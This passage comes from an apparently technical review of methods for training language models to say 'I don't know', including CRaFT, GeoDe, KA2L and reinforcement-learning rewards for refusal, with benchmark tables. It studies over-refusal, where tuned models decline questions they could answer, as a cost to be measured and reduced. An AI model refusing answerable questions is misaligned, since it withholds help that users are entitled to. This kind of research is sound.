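| LLaMA2, Natural Questions | 16.2 → 21.2 | 27.6 → 38.8 | 4.7 → 5.2 |
| LLaMA3, MMLU | 63.9 → 57.5 | 21.6 → 15.3 | 20.4 → 27.2 |
| LLaMA3, ARC-c | 79.4 → 75.8 | 16.2 → 14.9 | 12.2 → 13.9 |
| LLaMA3, TriviaQA | 45.4 → 49.1 | 13.2 → 18.0 | 18.8 → 12.8 |
| LLaMA3, Natural Questions | 17.2 → 22.3 | 25.6 → 41.6 | −0.1 → −5.8 |

Adding certainty raised THS in six of the eight cases and lowered it for LLaMA3 on both sets of open questions. The paper nevertheless describes the gain as general and credits it to less over-refusal. On the multiple-choice questions (MMLU and ARC-c), the models gave fewer right answers in all four cases, and THS rose because wrong answers fell enough to offset the loss. On the open questions, the models gave more right answers but also more wrong ones.

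With the rehearsal included, CRaFT had a higher THS than Cor-RAIT in all eight cases, but it gave fewer right answers in seven of them. On Natural Questions, the untuned LLaMA3 scored 5.0 when told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, compared with 0.4 for CRaFT.

The training mixture may have contributed to the refusals. Both Cor-RAIT and CRaFT used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one, although LLaMA3 initially got about two-thirds of the MMLU and TriviaQA questions right. Not all the lost right answers became refusals, since ordinary fine-tuning alone reduced LLaMA3's accuracy on TriviaQA from 66.8 to 55.0 percent.

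### Removing doubtful labels

Later methods try to make the labels cleaner. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly, but then uses gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model's weights. It keeps the "I don't know" examples whose gradients resemble the average for that group. During training, it gives more weight to the kept examples that should encourage refusal on unknown questions without encouraging it on known ones.

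An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, remove borderline questions with a probe. Their method, GeoDe, trains the probe to predict from the hidden states whether the model will answer correctly. The distance of a new question from the probe's dividing line is

d = |**w** · **h** + b| / ‖**w**‖

where **h** is the hidden state, **w** and *b* are the probe's fitted weights and constant, and ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**. GeoDe keeps the quarter of the questions furthest from the line and uses the probe's verdict to choose between an answer and "I don't know". Among the tenth of questions nearest the line, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so its verdicts there were little better than guesses.

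An and colleagues also tested a stricter version of R-Tuning that keeps a question only if ten replies are all right or all wrong. Their score, out of 100, combines how well the tuned model answers questions the original got right with how well it refuses those the original got wrong. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Selection of training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, one reply | 75.0 | 58.7 |
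| Ten replies, all right or all wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| GeoDe, hidden state before the answer | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| GeoDe, hidden state after the answer | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Questions nearest the line, before the answer | 73.2 | 58.0 |

Leaving borderline questions out of the training data helped, but the differences are small. The paper calls the ten-reply method inferior to GeoDe, but this is true only of the version that reads the hidden state before the answer. The score also assumes that the original model knew only what it answered correctly, so it gives no credit for a right answer to a question the original got wrong.

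In another experiment, An and colleagues kept the number of training examples at 20,000 and varied the share with answers. As that share rose, the tuned models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The developer's choice of mixture therefore partly determines how often a model refuses, whatever facts it holds. An and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning cannot eliminate both over-refusal and false answers at the same time.

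*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both questions they could not answer and harmful requests, and found that the order of training also matters. Starting with harmful requests substantially reduced the number of factual questions the models answered correctly, while the reverse order preserved it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that refusal often carries over poorly to new subjects and models, and that further fine-tuning can erode it. It traces refusals back to individual training examples to find which ones cause them.

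### Rewarding refusal

Reinforcement learning can work without a fixed list of which questions the model can answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a reward of 1 for a right short answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in the wrong format. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward for answering is *p*, so answering earns more reward than refusing when *p* is above 0.1. The model answers questions throughout training, so its rewards reflect its current abilities, which avoids the outdated labels that CRaFT tries to filter out.

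In one version of the experiment, the share of TriviaQA questions that Xiaomi's MiMo-7B model answered correctly rose from 36.5 to 45.9 percent, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 61.5 to 27.9 percent. Wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, and right answers rose mainly after that. On SimpleQA, a collection of much harder questions, the model mostly learned to refuse, with wrong answers falling from 51.1 to 14.2 percent and right answers rising only from 1.9 to 2.2 percent. The training also included mathematics and long answers, so the short-answer reward may not explain all of these changes.

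Wang and colleagues then trained a model on prompts, only half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know". When they tested it without the instruction, it refused none of the unanswerable questions. So if a tuned model doesn't refuse a question, that is poor evidence that it holds an answer, because the prompt may lack the instruction.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tunes a small Qwen model on examples of refusal, then trains it with reinforcement learning. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends refusal-aware tuning to models that receive documents with the question.

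### Choosing facts to teach

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide which facts to teach. *KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classes a question as "unknown" if semantic entropy is high. It trains a classifier to predict this from the hidden states, so sorting a large collection takes little compute. It then fine-tunes the model on the right answers to the unknown questions. R-Tuning-U would instead label many of these questions "I am unsure".

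They compared several training sets on medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a reply's wording matches the reference answer:

| Training questions | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| 5,000 known | 23.3 |
| 5,000 unknown | 30.0 |
| 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown | 30.2 |
| 10,000 unknown | 36.6 |

Adding 5,000 "known" questions to 5,000 "unknown" ones made almost no difference, while adding another 5,000 "unknown" ones helped considerably. Uncertainty seems useful for choosing training data, even if it does not show why the model's answers vary. Training may help as much with a fact the model can't reliably recall as with one it lacks.

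The method misses questions that a model confidently gets wrong. The semantic entropy of the answers is low, so Yin and colleagues would class these questions as known and leave them out of the training set. Checking a sample of the "known" questions against reference answers would find some of these errors. ROUGE-L also doesn't measure whether training on unfamiliar facts made the models guess more on other questions, which was the problem R-Tuning was meant to solve.
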